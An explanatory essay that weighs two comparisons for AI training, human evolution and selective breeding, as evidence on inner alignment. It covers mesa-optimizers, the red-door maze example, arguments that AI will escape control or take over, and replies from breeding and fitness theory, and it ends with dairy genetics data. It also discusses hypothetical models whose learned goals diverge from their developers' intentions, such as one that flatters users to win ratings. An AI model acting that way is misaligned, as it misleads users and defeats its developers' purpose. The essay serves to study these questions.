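# Does selecting for a trait produce that trait? Selective breeding, human evolution and inner alignment

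## The argument from human evolution and the reply from breeding

In AI safety, the evolution argument compares training an AI system with the natural selection that produced humans. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many copies of their genes, yet their descendants use contraception and mostly do not care about gene copies. Its proponents conclude that training an AI towards a goal may leave it with a different goal. The breeding reply compares training with selective breeding instead. Farmers and dog breeders choose what to select for and mostly seem to get it. If training an AI is closer to breeding than to natural selection, human evolution is a poor guide to what training will produce.

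### Selection, breeding and training

Natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the variation. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on evolution and AI, takes these three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. The variants that reproduce better become more common with each generation, without anyone having to choose them.

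To a first approximation, this process raises inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in spreading its genes through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives' offspring. Relatives count in proportion to the variable genes they share. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) that a sister counts one half because she has an even chance of sharing any given variant. The evolution argument comes mainly from the writing of Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

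In selective breeding, a person decides which animals reproduce. A farmer who breeds only from the best milkers raises the herd's average yield if cows inherit some of the difference in yield. *Origins of Innovation*, a review of Russell's 1986 history of animal breeding, describes how people had to discover that both parents contribute about equally, that chance plays a large part, and that selection over many generations can shift a whole population.

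Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The developer defines a loss, a score that is high when the network's outputs are bad. Training then works out, for every parameter, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the parameter a small step that way:

new value = old value − (step size × slope of the loss)

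The introductory guide *How neural networks are trained*, from ml4a, compares training to walking down a mountain one step at a time, with some risk of getting stuck in a small valley on the way.

Reinforcement learning suits tasks where nobody can write down the right output in advance. The model acts, a reward function scores what it did, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually begin by training a model to predict the next word in a large body of text. They then apply reinforcement learning, for instance with ratings from people, to turn the predictor into an assistant. Both stages use gradient descent to adjust the model. The score that guides these adjustments, whether a loss or a reward, is the training criterion.

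### Outer and inner alignment

Training can go wrong in two ways. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the names the field now uses for them. An outer alignment failure occurs when the training criterion doesn't capture what the developer wanted. An inner alignment failure occurs when the trained model pursues a goal (the learned goal) that differs from the training criterion.

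Their example is a program that learns to find its way through mazes. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. Going to the door and going to something red therefore earn exactly the same reward throughout training. Suppose the developer then puts the program into a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. If it heads for a blue door, it has learned the criterion. Heading just as competently for the red objects would be an inner failure, because the program would have learned something else, and the developer could not have detected this from its training scores. An outer failure would occur if the developer wanted the program to leave the building but rewarded it for reaching any door, including a cupboard door, since a program that learned this criterion perfectly might never get outside.

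The blue doors are an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which a system was shaped and those in which it later acts. Inner alignment failures tend to stay hidden until such a shift occurs.

Hubinger and colleagues define inner alignment only for a model that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches among possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. They coined the word "mesa-optimizer" for such a model. Many products of optimization are not optimizers. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. The restriction matters for any comparison with animals because the evolution argument concerns humans, who plan a great deal, while the breeding reply draws on cows, chickens and dogs, which plan much less.

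The same paper uses evolution to illustrate the inner gap. Plants follow heuristics fixed by selection, but humans pursue goals, and those goals do not include increasing the frequency of their genes. In a footnote, the paper calls this "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and warns that it does not hold up under intense scrutiny, though others have relied on it much more heavily.

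### The argument from evolution

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay contained the core of the argument, including the example of condoms, but it was about human nature. The version about AI appears in his *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. According to AI Frontiers' summary (2025), the book's thesis is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Its fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", and the book's website supplements it with *Resources for Chapter 4*. The combined argument runs as follows.

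1. Natural selection shaped human ancestors by a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The resulting minds do not pursue that criterion. They pursue many other things, such as sweet food, sex, status and the welfare of their children, which went along with fitness in the ancestral environment.
3. When humans became capable enough to remake their environment, those pursuits and fitness came apart.
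4. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respect that matters. It adjusts a system according to how well the system performs on a criterion, and this does not write the criterion into the system as its goal.
5. So a highly capable AI will probably pursue something other than its training criterion, and the difference will show once its powers and surroundings have changed.

Contraception is the standard example for the third premise. Sexual desire led to children until people invented ways to separate the two, and the desire continued as before. The book also gives the example of sucralose, an artificial sweetener. A taste for sweetness led human ancestors to ripe fruit and its calories. Sucralose satisfies the same taste with almost no calories, and people buy it for that reason.

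*Thou Art Godshatter* gives a historical explanation for why natural selection did not produce creatures that want to spread their genes. Before animals could reason about distant consequences, their brains learned from immediate rewards. An apple tastes good now, but the animal cannot foresee that eating it will help it survive the winter and mate in spring. When human ancestors became able to plan, they used planning to pursue the same kinds of rewards. This was a much smaller change than rebuilding the whole system around one abstract goal. That goal was also unavailable, since nobody had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century.

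On this account, the mismatch in humans arose because local rewards came first, intelligence later, and the concept of genetic fitness last. A language model, by contrast, is trained on text about its developers' aims before reinforcement learning begins. This difference does not refute the fourth premise, since a model can understand an aim without adopting it. But even if language models end up with a similar mismatch, it may not be for the same reason as in humans.

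### What follows from one case

The argument jumps from "can" to "probably will". The weak conclusion is that a process can optimise hard for one thing and produce a mind that wants another. One example is enough to establish this, and hardly anyone in the debate denies it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who made the breeding reply early, accepts it. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) lists among the agreements that training an AI to maximise a reward does not in general make it want reward.

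The strong conclusion is that developers should expect a mismatch and will find it very hard to prevent. One example cannot establish how often mismatches happen, so this conclusion needs further support, and *AGI Ruin* offers some. It argues that humans are "the only case we know about" in which an outer process of optimization produced general intelligence, so their case should count for more than any number of cases in which it produced something simpler. The timing was also bad, because the mismatch appeared late and suddenly. Yudkowsky estimates that human wants stayed roughly in line with fitness through some 40,000 of the 50,000 years in which modern humans rose to dominance, and even the arrival of farming did not break the link at once. The break came with a burst of technology that was far too fast for natural selection to keep up.

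The other support is an argument about feedback that does not depend on the human example. An agent with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, and training corrects the beliefs when those predictions fail. There is roughly one right answer to what the world is like, so different training processes converge on it. Nothing similar constrains goals, because training does not correct a goal that agrees with the criterion on every training case and departs from it elsewhere. *AGI Ruin* infers that once a system begins to generalise far beyond its training, its abilities will generalise further than its alignment.

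The book's argument from the analogy to the claim in its title has more steps than critics sometimes allow. It uses the human case, together with examples of odd behaviour in existing AI models, to show that the link between training and preferences is complicated and poorly understood. The chapter adds that some of the complications will be hard to detect or repair, and that some will appear only after an AI has reflected on itself or built further AIs. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the chapter, suggests that present models are acquiring shallow drives a little like a squirrel's, but treats this as one possible route among several. It predicts trouble from any method of growing a superintelligence, including methods with no parallel in biology.

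So if a critic shows that gradient descent differs from natural selection, the book loses the one observed case in which things went the way it predicts, but it is not refuted. Its strong conclusion must then rest on the argument about feedback and on claims about how well developers can find and fix faults. The feedback argument also has a weakness, because it assumes that the range of training cases is fixed and that the goal and the criterion diverge only outside that range. Whoever picks the training cases can try to include cases where the two diverge.

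### The reply from breeding

The reply starts from that somebody. Nobody showed human ancestors a contraceptive and bred only from those who declined it. A breeder with an interest in the matter could have done so, at least in principle. As premises:

1. A breeder chooses the criterion of selection and, to a large extent, the environment in which the animals live and perform.
2. Under these conditions selection for a trait generally produces that trait, and this holds for dispositions such as friendliness as well as for yields of milk or meat.
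3. AI developers also choose their criterion and their training situations, so AI training resembles breeding more than it resembles natural selection.
4. A disposition that training has instilled will last as the system becomes more capable, at least if developers keep selecting for it along the way.
5. So developers who train an AI for a trait, and do it carefully, can expect to get something close to the trait.

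In the maze example, the third premise means that the developer can paint some of the training doors blue. A program that only seeks red things would then lose reward, and gradient descent would change it.

The book's supplement rejects the third premise outright. It argues that humans developing modern AI are in the position of natural selection, not of an engineer who designs a machine from first principles. This contrast leaves out the breeder, who, like natural selection, works with almost no understanding of a cow's internal workings but still decides which cows have calves. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is over whether it matters more that developers don't understand a system's internals or that they choose what to select for.

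Defenders of the evolution argument can also grant the resemblance and attack the second premise. Selection constrains only what it acts on. A tiger is bright orange because its prey cannot easily tell orange from green, and a deer that knew everything about how well tigers hide from deer would still not guess the colour. On this objection, breeders meet few such surprises because they start from a known animal with a known range of variation, while AI developers start from a random network and may meet many. Some also dispute the fourth premise. *AGI Ruin* tells readers to be suspicious of anyone who prefers comparisons in which no general intelligence appeared, and the breeding of dogs and cattle is such a comparison.

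### Who has made the reply

Christiano gave an early version in 2018, in the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky's critique of a plan for building trustworthy AI out of systems that imitate people. He was replying to a commenter who had quoted an interview in which Yudkowsky likened natural selection to gradient descent. Christiano answered that nothing in evolution was aimed at securing good behaviour in new conditions, so the analogy showed that the problem exists but gave little evidence of how hard it is. He added that, even with the methods of the time, developers who wanted an AI to care about X would train it on situations where X and rival goals diverge, or where the AI seems to be unobserved. They could also have a nearly as capable system help oversee the one in training.

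Christiano's last point used breeding to discuss the choice of target. Making an AI corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, seemed to him much more like breeding an animal for docility than like breeding it to care about some precise and complicated thing, and he thought there was a reasonable chance that people could already breed docile superhumans. This is narrower than the claim that selecting for any trait produces it, because it depends on docility being an easy target.

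Four years later, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* gave a general version of the reply. In item 18 of his disagreements, Christiano calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy for machine learning, mainly because people can deliberately shape the training, and considers animal breeding a better one. He thinks breeding suggests "a different and much more tentative conclusion". He expects that humans bred for corrigibility and friendliness would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. He warns that he states most of his disagreements without argument, and he cites no breeding experiment for this one.

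Zack M. Davis's *The Standard Analogy* (2024) presents the dispute as a play with two characters. Doomimir Doomovitch is sure that present methods cannot produce an aligned AI, and Simplicia Optimistovna doubts this. Doomimir offers human evolution as empirical evidence for his view, an analogy Simplicia has heard for fifteen years. They argue about whether "We train for X and get X" may count as a step in a plan for making AI safe. Simplicia says that experience supports it, since developers successfully train networks for very specific tasks, and that "even selective breeding basically works", as loyal dogs and meaty livestock show. Doomimir answers with breeding programmes that went wrong, including one that selected productive hens and got aggressive ones.

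In response, Simplicia agrees that it would be foolish to assume that a system trained on a reward will pursue the reward. She says that whether training for X yields X depends on X and on the training. She now defends a different claim, that people can learn to predict what a given training set-up will produce and choose set-ups accordingly. She also makes two arguments that go beyond breeding. First, she questions whether fitness was ever the target of human evolution in the sense that the argument from evolution needs. Second, she attributes the human outcome to sparse feedback, which AI developers can replace with much richer feedback.

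Simplicia and the book differ on how much could have been predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares say that no one could have foreseen sucralose from the selection pressures on early humans. Simplicia thinks that aliens who watched those humans could have predicted that their civilised descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun, and not about gene frequencies. Both can be right, because the ancestral diet makes a taste for sweetness predictable but not a particular zero-calorie molecule. How reassuring such general predictions are depends on how exact a forecast safety requires, and the characters disagree about this near the end of the dialogue. Simplicia suspects that an approximately right outcome might keep much of the future's value. Doomimir compares the target to a string of 100 bits, of which present methods might secure a few.

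*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a post from early 2026 on the forum LessWrong, states the premises most fully and replies directly to the 2025 book. It compares developers, who choose the text a model learns from and design the environments in which it earns reward, to breeders, who choose the surroundings in which an animal must do well. Its main example is dogs, because people bred them to get along with people. The post then argues that gradient descent is fine-grained, like learning in a human brain, and lets developers choose what to reward, as breeders do. In its account, breeding is coarse, while the brain's rewards are fixed and some of them encourage cruelty or cheating.

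The post claims that developers have "complete control" over what they reward. This is probably an overstatement, and the premise doesn't need it. Developers can reward only what they can score, and as the post notes, a model that comforts a distressed user and one that flatters the same user may both earn high ratings. The post's conclusion is more cautious. It concedes that a superintelligence with the psychology of a dog might replace humanity with ideal owners, and that no analogy can substitute for studying how trained models behave.

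### Which evidence bears on which premise

No animal can count as evidence for or against the reply until we define "getting X" and what it means for natural selection to have aimed at fitness. The first premise of the evolution argument depends on the second definition.

Dairy cattle and broilers (chickens raised for meat) provide the most favourable test of the premise that selection produces the trait, because breeders can weigh milk and meat. They also show what else changes in an animal when one trait changes greatly. Laying hens test whether choosing the criterion gives the breeder as much control as the reply assumes, since a hen's output depends partly on the birds around her. Dogs and farm foxes matter more for AI because they were selected for a disposition towards people, which is the kind of trait a developer would want to instil.

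Each argument has a premise that likens AI training to a biological process. Both premises depend on how much detail the feedback carries, which differs enormously between natural selection, a breeder's choice of parents and gradient descent. No one has tested in animals the premise that a disposition lasts as capability grows, because no breeder has bred a species to human intelligence. The evidence on that premise is indirect, and much of it is argument. Researchers can test the conclusions of both arguments directly, without an analogy, by training a model on a chosen criterion, changing the situation and observing which goal the model then pursues. However, they can do this only at the level of ability that models have reached.

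## What "select for X, get X" can mean

The claim that selecting for a trait produces the trait can mean at least five things:

1. The measured trait moves in the chosen direction. A farmer breeds from the cows with the highest recorded yields, and their daughters' yields are higher.
2. The measured trait moves, and nothing else that the breeder cares about gets worse.
3. The breeder gets the intended trait, which may differ from the measured one. A farmer may record litres of milk but want a cow that makes money.
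4. The animal itself is motivated towards X. It tries to bring X about, and looks for another way when something blocks the first.
5. The disposition holds in new conditions, where nobody selected for it.

People who use the slogan rarely state which of these they mean, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

### A cow and a herding dog

Dairy cows fit the claim about the measured trait very well. Breeders weigh the milk and choose parents by those records, and yields go up. The claims about side effects and the intended trait need separate evidence, because the cow's health and fertility may suffer and the extra milk may not be profitable. The claim about motivation doesn't apply, because a cow presumably has no wish to give milk. Her udder makes it after she has calved, whatever she wants. When new conditions such as poor grazing reduce her yield, she doesn't try to restore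 it.

A herding dog is a better test of motivation. Breeders kept the dogs that gathered and drove sheep well, and a good herding dog seems to want to herd. It starts without a command, needs no food as a reward and frets when it has no work. But the farmer wants sheep in a pen, while the dog may want only to circle moving creatures and hold them together. Both wants lead to the same behaviour on a hillside full of sheep, but in a suburban garden a collie may round up children or try to head off bicycles. The dog's disposition has held in new conditions but no longer serves the farmer's purpose. "The disposition holds" can therefore mean either that the animal keeps behaving the same way or that its behaviour keeps producing the same result, and a developer usually needs the second.

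Inner alignment depends on the claims about motivation and new conditions. A rise in the measured trait gives no information about goals. A gap between the measured trait and the intended one is an outer failure, and it can occur in creatures with no goals. Doomimir, the pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, mentions insects selected for small subpopulations. A breeder might have expected the insects to breed less, but they ate larvae instead, which also reduced their numbers.

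Meaty livestock, one of Simplicia's examples of success, are like dairy cows, since the animal need not want to produce meat. Her example of language models that speak perfect English is probably more like milk production than loyalty, since a model could use its English for any goal or none. Of her examples, only the loyal dog clearly involves a disposition, so it bears most directly on inner alignment.

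Motivation matters to a developer because it affects what a system will do in new conditions. A system that plans can find means it never used in training, and its goal determines which it chooses. There is no general rule for how far a trained disposition will extend beyond training. Doomimir grants that the shortest program that does modular arithmetic (in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock) correctly for every input up to a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) would probably work for larger inputs too. But he takes this to be a fact about those particular training and test cases and a search that tries the shortest programs first, and he denies that it supports any general claim about what an AI will want.

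### What X was in human evolution

In the evolution argument, X is inclusive genetic fitness, which humans do not want. Simplicia questions this choice of X. If fitness means "that which got selected for", then when a farmer breeds from the best milkers, those are the fittest cows. It would still be odd to say that the farmer is breeding cows for fitness and not for milk. Simplicia argues that nature should be described the same way, as having selected humans for mating, hunting, gathering, making allies and avoiding disease. People still largely want these things or similar ones, so the human case looks much more like training for X and getting X.

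*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* applies the same standard to dogs. It argues that saying people optimised dogs for inclusive genetic fitness is misleading, because people selected for good behaviour in the surroundings where the dogs lived. It compares this mistake to assuming that reinforcement learning produces a model that tries to maximise reward everywhere.

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, by Kaj Sotala, makes this point by arguing about what fitness is. In the simplest definition, an individual's fitness is the number of offspring it leaves to the next generation. A moth that has 300 offspring, 1% of which survive to breed, has a fitness of 3.

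Sotala's main example is a breeder who likes pale moths. One gene, with a light and a dark variant, largely sets the colour. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two light copies, 48 carry one of each, and 16 carry two dark copies, which makes 120 light copies and 80 dark ones. The breeder lets all 36 of the palest moths breed, along with 36 of the intermediate ones and 8 of the darkest. Each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene:

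light: (36 × 100) + (36 × 50) = 5,400 copies from 120, a fitness of 45

dark: (36 × 50) + (8 × 100) = 2,600 copies from 80, a fitness of 32.5

The breeder's target is pale colour, and the light variant's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. If the breeder had chosen dark moths instead, the dark variant would have had the higher fitness. Whichever variant the breeder favours is the fittest by definition, so fitness measures how strongly the breeder favours a trait.

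In the wild, selection can reverse direction. When factory soot blackened parts of England, birds could spot pale peppered moths more easily, and dark ones spread. Pale ones became common again after the air cleared. Sotala concludes that natural selection favours a changing series of traits rather than a fixed target. It also does not always raise average fitness. Suppose some bushes evolve trunks and shade out their neighbours. The trunks spread, but once every plant has one, the plants shade each other, spend much of their energy on wood and bear less fruit than the bushes did.

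Sotala concludes that we never had reason to expect human minds to pursue fitness, but we do have reason to expect them to pursue what selection favoured, such as care for offspring. Most people do care for their offspring. Sotala also concludes that a model trained to classify pictures should be more likely than an evolved animal to do what its training selected for, because the developer keeps the criterion constant. Sotala offers this as weak evidence that good dispositions will last as AI becomes more capable.

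The post also disputes the usual story about contraception. Parents limited their families by infanticide or neglect long before modern contraceptives, and family size has long followed the economic value of children, who are a burden to foragers but an asset to farmers. On this view, people evolved to weigh children against other things, and modern families are small because people are doing the same in new circumstances. One critic replied that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already been through the heavy strain of pregnancy. Modern contraception may therefore have changed the outcome considerably, even if parents always had some control.

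### Replies to Sotala

Biologists often treat fitness as if it were a target. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (Levin and Grafen, 2019) says most biologists interested in design agree that natural selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximising inclusive fitness. The paper accepts that other quantities, such as offspring number, predict changes in gene frequencies in a wider range of mathematical models, but defends inclusive fitness as a framework for organising research. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* also calls the principle an approximation, and credits it with testable predictions, such as those about the virulence of parasites.

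These predictions do not require the organism to want fitness, since a parasite has no concept of it. They show that fitness can be more than a label given afterwards to whichever traits spread. For example, a biologist who knows that the trees are black with soot can predict that dark moths will become more common.

A commenter who accepted most of Sotala's biology objected that a breeder could draw "light" or "dark" out of a hat and then breed for that colour. In the wild, the surroundings change first, and then whichever colour helps moths survive and reproduce spreads. Survival and reproduction explain both the rise and the decline of the dark moths, so they are better candidates for the target than either colour. This is also the main weakness in Davis's symmetry, because a farmer wants milk regardless of which cows leave the most calves, and natural selection has no separate goal of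 that kind.

The commenter held that natural selection is still a reasonable analogy for inner misalignment, and that the analogy requires only drives that once led to reproduction and still operate but now have different consequences, not a fixed target. In reply, Sotala agreed that a trained disposition may drift by some unknown amount when conditions change, but rejected the claim that human history gives strong reason to expect an AI's behaviour to drift until its original goal is unrecognisable.

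They still disagreed about how far behaviour can shift when the underlying drives stay the same. The commenter pointed out that some drives, such as blinking, amount to fixed behaviours, while others, such as curiosity or the fear of death, set a goal and leave us to reason out how to reach it. People eradicated smallpox for very old motives, using methods their ancestors could not have imagined. An AI with abstract drives could change its conduct just as suddenly. Sotala answered that ancient people would have understood a story about healers who destroyed a disease for ever, and might have cheered. If an AI carried its drives into new conditions in that way, people would generally be happy with the result. But the ancients would have cheered because they shared the motive, and it is uncertain whether an AI shares its developers' motives.

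Another comment bears more directly on Sotala's hopes for a constant criterion. While a species lives in a cold place, selection favours long fur, but it equally favours the rule "long fur in the cold, short fur in the heat", and it favours fitness. These three descriptions agree while the cold lasts, so selection could not target fitness separately from the particular traits. Similarly, a developer who rewards care for human values also rewards anything else that matches such care in every training case. Keeping the criterion constant does not separate them, just as it did not separate doors from red things in the maze.

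### Whether humans are misaligned with evolution

In the post *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell denies that the human case is a failure. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's term for a moment when an AI's abilities generalise to new conditions and its alignment does not. Cannell scores evolution's success by the number of copies of a species' genes. If a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. Cannell argues that a serious misalignment would have left different evidence, such as the ruins of intelligent species that lost interest in reproduction and died out, but no one has found such ruins.

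The pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre replied that natural selection promotes genes that become more common relative to their rivals within a population, whether or not they make the population larger. Suppose carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but each copy of A makes every member reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects. Gene A will spread until every member carries it, even if the species then goes extinct, and gene B will disappear. TekhneMakre noted that this assumes the environment can support only a limited number of members, as is usual once a species has filled its niche. Cannell answered that competition between larger groups can check genes like A. TekhneMakre accepted that such competition exists but thought it far weaker than selection within a species. If so, a large human population is a doubtful measure of what selection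 was favouring.

Cannell and TekhneMakre continued the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Cannell said that individual failures to reproduce prove nothing, because in many species only a few individuals reproduce. TekhneMakre proposed asking instead whether a person could obviously have had more offspring just by trying. Many people could, since few men show much interest in donating sperm and many couples who could raise children avoid pregnancy. Cannell pointed to exceptions, including men who go to great lengths to father children through donation for little or no pay. TekhneMakre agreed that a few people seem to aim at this, but thought they were very rare.

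The test of what people could do is better for inner alignment because it distinguishes failing to reproduce from not being interested in reproducing. Cannell rejected it, arguing that the reason for a failure makes no difference to evolution. The reason makes no difference to gene frequencies, but we need to know it to tell what a mind pursues.

Cannell also said that the species-level argument offers limited comfort. A population can be well aligned even when nearly all its members are not, because their differences cancel out. An AI that took over the world on its own would be more like a single medieval person who gained control of the world by magic. Cannell put the chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by the standard of genetic fitness at between 50% and 90%, and said that this leaves a high probability of doom. The species-level argument therefore supports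 optimism mainly about a future with many AI systems, none of them in sole control.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 LessWrong post, defends the human record differently, arguing that most people are "somewhat" aligned with the propagation of their genes because most want a future containing many people like themselves. The post distinguishes the gene as a unit of heredity from the gene as a stretch of DNA. Selection acts on inherited traits, so an animal gains nothing by filling its cells with extra copies of its DNA. On this view, wanting one's traits passed on is the same as wanting one's genes passed on.

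The distinction matters for a thought experiment in Yudkowsky and Soares's *A lot of people want kids*, on their book's website. They imagine a safe treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery and gives the child a longer life free of illness. They expect many parents would be thrilled and the treatment would eventually become universal, which would show that people like having children but don't care about propagating DNA. If *The Evolution Argument Sucks* is right about genes, the example shows little, because selection never rewarded attachment to DNA as a molecule. The example would show more if the treated children couldn't pass on their traits and parents still didn't mind.

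Yudkowsky and Soares's other evidence does not depend on the molecule. People compete much harder for promotions and places at famous universities than for chances to donate to sperm and egg banks, which have to pay their donors. Births per woman have fallen in every region since 1950, to two or fewer in the most industrialised regions.

Falling birth rates are weaker evidence than they look, because fitness also depends on whether the children survive and reproduce. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* followed three generations of Finnish families through church registers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and found evidence of a trade-off between the number and the quality of offspring. According to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, many evolutionary demographers have argued that small modern families may be adaptive for this reason, if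 the economic rewards are large enough. But *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares several evolutionary explanations, including two that class low fertility as not adaptive. In the "adaptive lag" hypothesis, natural selection never shaped human psychology to optimise family size, and contraception then separated sex from reproduction. In the other, parents put their resources into skills and knowledge. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that behavioural ecologists have tended to assume that people in industrial societies do not maximise fitness, and that this may be partly why such people have been studied less.

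The trade-off can explain why a couple stops at two children, but not why so few men donate sperm. A donor pays nothing towards the child's upbringing, so he gives up almost nothing that his other children need.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that a stronger urge to reproduce might have left fewer people alive today, because people's other interests led to industry and then population growth. A commenter doubted that anyone could measure this. The commenter wrote that humans, measured by births, are doing "way better than chance but way worse than the optimum", and that whether to call this aligned is a matter of interpretation. The commenter would probably call an AI with the same relation to its training signal "inner misaligned", but also thought the analogy was bad.

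### How much of the gap matters

The two sides agree on much of the psychology. Nobody in the debate thinks that humans care only about genetic fitness. *Thou Art Godshatter* describes what creatures like that would do. They would have sex only to reproduce, and would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she became a net burden, and then kill herself. According to a comment on Soares's post *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, evolutionary psychologists, led by Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, stopped seeing people as fitness maximizers in the late 1980s. They came to see people as carrying out many particular adaptations, each of which tracks something that used to correlate with fitness, such as food, mates or kin.

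Soares separates this fact from a more controversial claim, that a future shaped by an AI whose objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness would not be particularly good. He argues that hard optimisation exaggerates small differences. A parent's love for a child and the spread of the parent's genes go together in ordinary life, but they would no longer go together if the child could live without a genome. The human case is not enough to support the controversial claim, which also depends on how much power the AI has and how hard it optimises. Cannell's medieval magician raises the same issue, but Cannell is more hopeful.

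Soares also accepts that evolution cannot want anything, but does not find this reassuring, because an AI might likewise regard human wishes as too incoherent to count as clear goals, and would have no reason to care about them if they were clear. During the dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre similarly concluded that natural selection has no plans or preferences about the future, and stopped using the word "misaligned" for humans and evolution. TekhneMakre proposed "selection-misaligned" instead, for cases where a process selects strongly for X and produces a planner that pursues something else. This term keeps the evolution argument's point about inner alignment without suggesting that humans have disobeyed someone.

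### Choosing X before the result

If X can mean anything that selection turned out to favour, "select for X, get X" is always true. A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* took this position openly, writing of natural selection that "we can never be misaligned with it, it's just what's happening." TekhneMakre had already accused Cannell of something close to it. Misalignment is impossible by construction if someone can run a large search, pick out an extreme result and declare that the search was for that result all along.

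Davis's list of mating, hunting and finding allies is not empty in this way, because people could have lost interest in sex or friendship once they lived in cities, but did not. The list therefore supports the claim that drives selected for in one environment can survive a very large change of environment. However, Davis and Sotala drew up their lists with modern humans in view, which makes it easy to include the drives that lasted and leave out any that faded. A fair test would draw up the list from ancestral conditions alone, as Simplicia's alien observers would have to do.

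Even a list that passed this test would leave a developer with a problem. Suppose a company rewards a model for answers that users like, hoping to get honest help, and the model comes to want users to like its answers. By the standard Simplicia applies to nature, the company selected for X and got X, but it did not get honest help. The description of X affects which kind of failure a case looks like. If X in human evolution was fitness, the human case looks like an inner failure, because the goal differs from the criterion. If X was the list of drives, the goal matches the criterion, but the criterion falls short of reproduction in all conditions, which looks like an outer failure. The company's loss is the same under either description, but the remedy may differ. An outer failure calls for a better criterion, and an inner failure calls for training cases that distinguish the criterion from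 other goals the model might learn.

A breeder can avoid naming X afterwards by writing down the trait and how to measure it before choosing which animals will be parents. Farm records can then show whether selection succeeded or failed in producing that trait.

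## Yield in livestock: what responds to selection and what changes with it

Milk and meat are the most favourable cases for the breeding reply. They are also useful as evidence because researchers have kept a few herds and flocks unselected, and comparing these with selected animals separates genetic change from the effects of better feeding.

### The breeder's equation

Suppose the cows in a herd give 9,000 kg of milk a year on average, and the farmer breeds only from animals that are 1,000 kg better than that. The breeder's equation predicts how much better the next generation will be:

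R = h² × S

S is the selection differential, the gap between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole herd. R is the response, the gap between the offspring's average and the old herd average. The remaining term, h², is the heritability of the trait, meaning the share of its variation that is due to additive genetic differences. Gene effects are additive when they simply sum, so that a parent passes on half of its total no matter which genes the other parent supplies. If the heritability of milk yield is 0.3, then

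R = 0.3 × 1,000 kg = 300 kg

The daughters will average about 9,300 kg, not 10,000. Most of their parents' advantage came from causes that calves don't inherit, such as good pasture, a year without illness, or a combination of genes that broke up when eggs and sperm formed. But the 300 kg gain lasts, and the farmer can start the next round of selection from 9,300 kg.

The calculation assumes that both parents are 1,000 kg better. Bulls give no milk, so breeders judge a bull by his daughters' yields or, since about 2009, by his DNA. A farmer who chose cows carefully and bulls at random would halve S and gain only 150 kg.

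A trait's heritability depends on the population and environment, and it can be zero. In a herd of clones, every difference in yield would come from the environment, so breeding from the best cows would not raise yield. Selection needs genetic variation because it can only act on variants that some animals already carry. Mutation supplies new variants, but slowly and regardless of whether they are useful to the breeder.

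How fast a population changes per year depends on more than heritability. VanRaden (2004), in *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit*, a review of US dairy breeding, gives the standard relationship in words. As a formula it is

progress per year = (intensity × accuracy × genetic standard deviation) ÷ years per generation

Intensity is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents exceed the average. Accuracy is how closely the breeder's estimates of genetic merit match the animals' true merit. Chickens allow high intensity and have short generations. According to the University of Alberta, a hen can have about 120 offspring a year and a cock close to 1,000, whereas a cow may have one calf. A chicken breeder can therefore breed from a much smaller and better fraction of each generation.

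### Forty years of milk

Holsteins, the black-and-white breed that dominates American dairying, gave 6,309 kg of milk a year in 1964 and 11,324 kg in 2004, a rise of 79%. Farmers also changed what cows ate and how they lived during those years, so the rise alone doesn't show that selection worked. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) separates the two causes by comparing two lines of Holsteins that the University of Minnesota had kept side by side since 1964. Breeders selected only one line for high milk yield, and both lived under the same management. The selected line's yield rose at a nearly constant rate, as the national average did, while the unselected line's yield stayed the same.

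UW–Madison Extension's *Cow fertility in the post genomic era* attributes roughly 60% of the rise in milk per cow over the last 60 years to genetics and 40% to better management. The Minnesota herd suggests a smaller role for management, since the unselected cows did not improve at all. One explanation is that richer feed and better care raise yield mainly in cows with the genes to use them. If so, part of the gain depends on both causes together, and any exact split is somewhat arbitrary.

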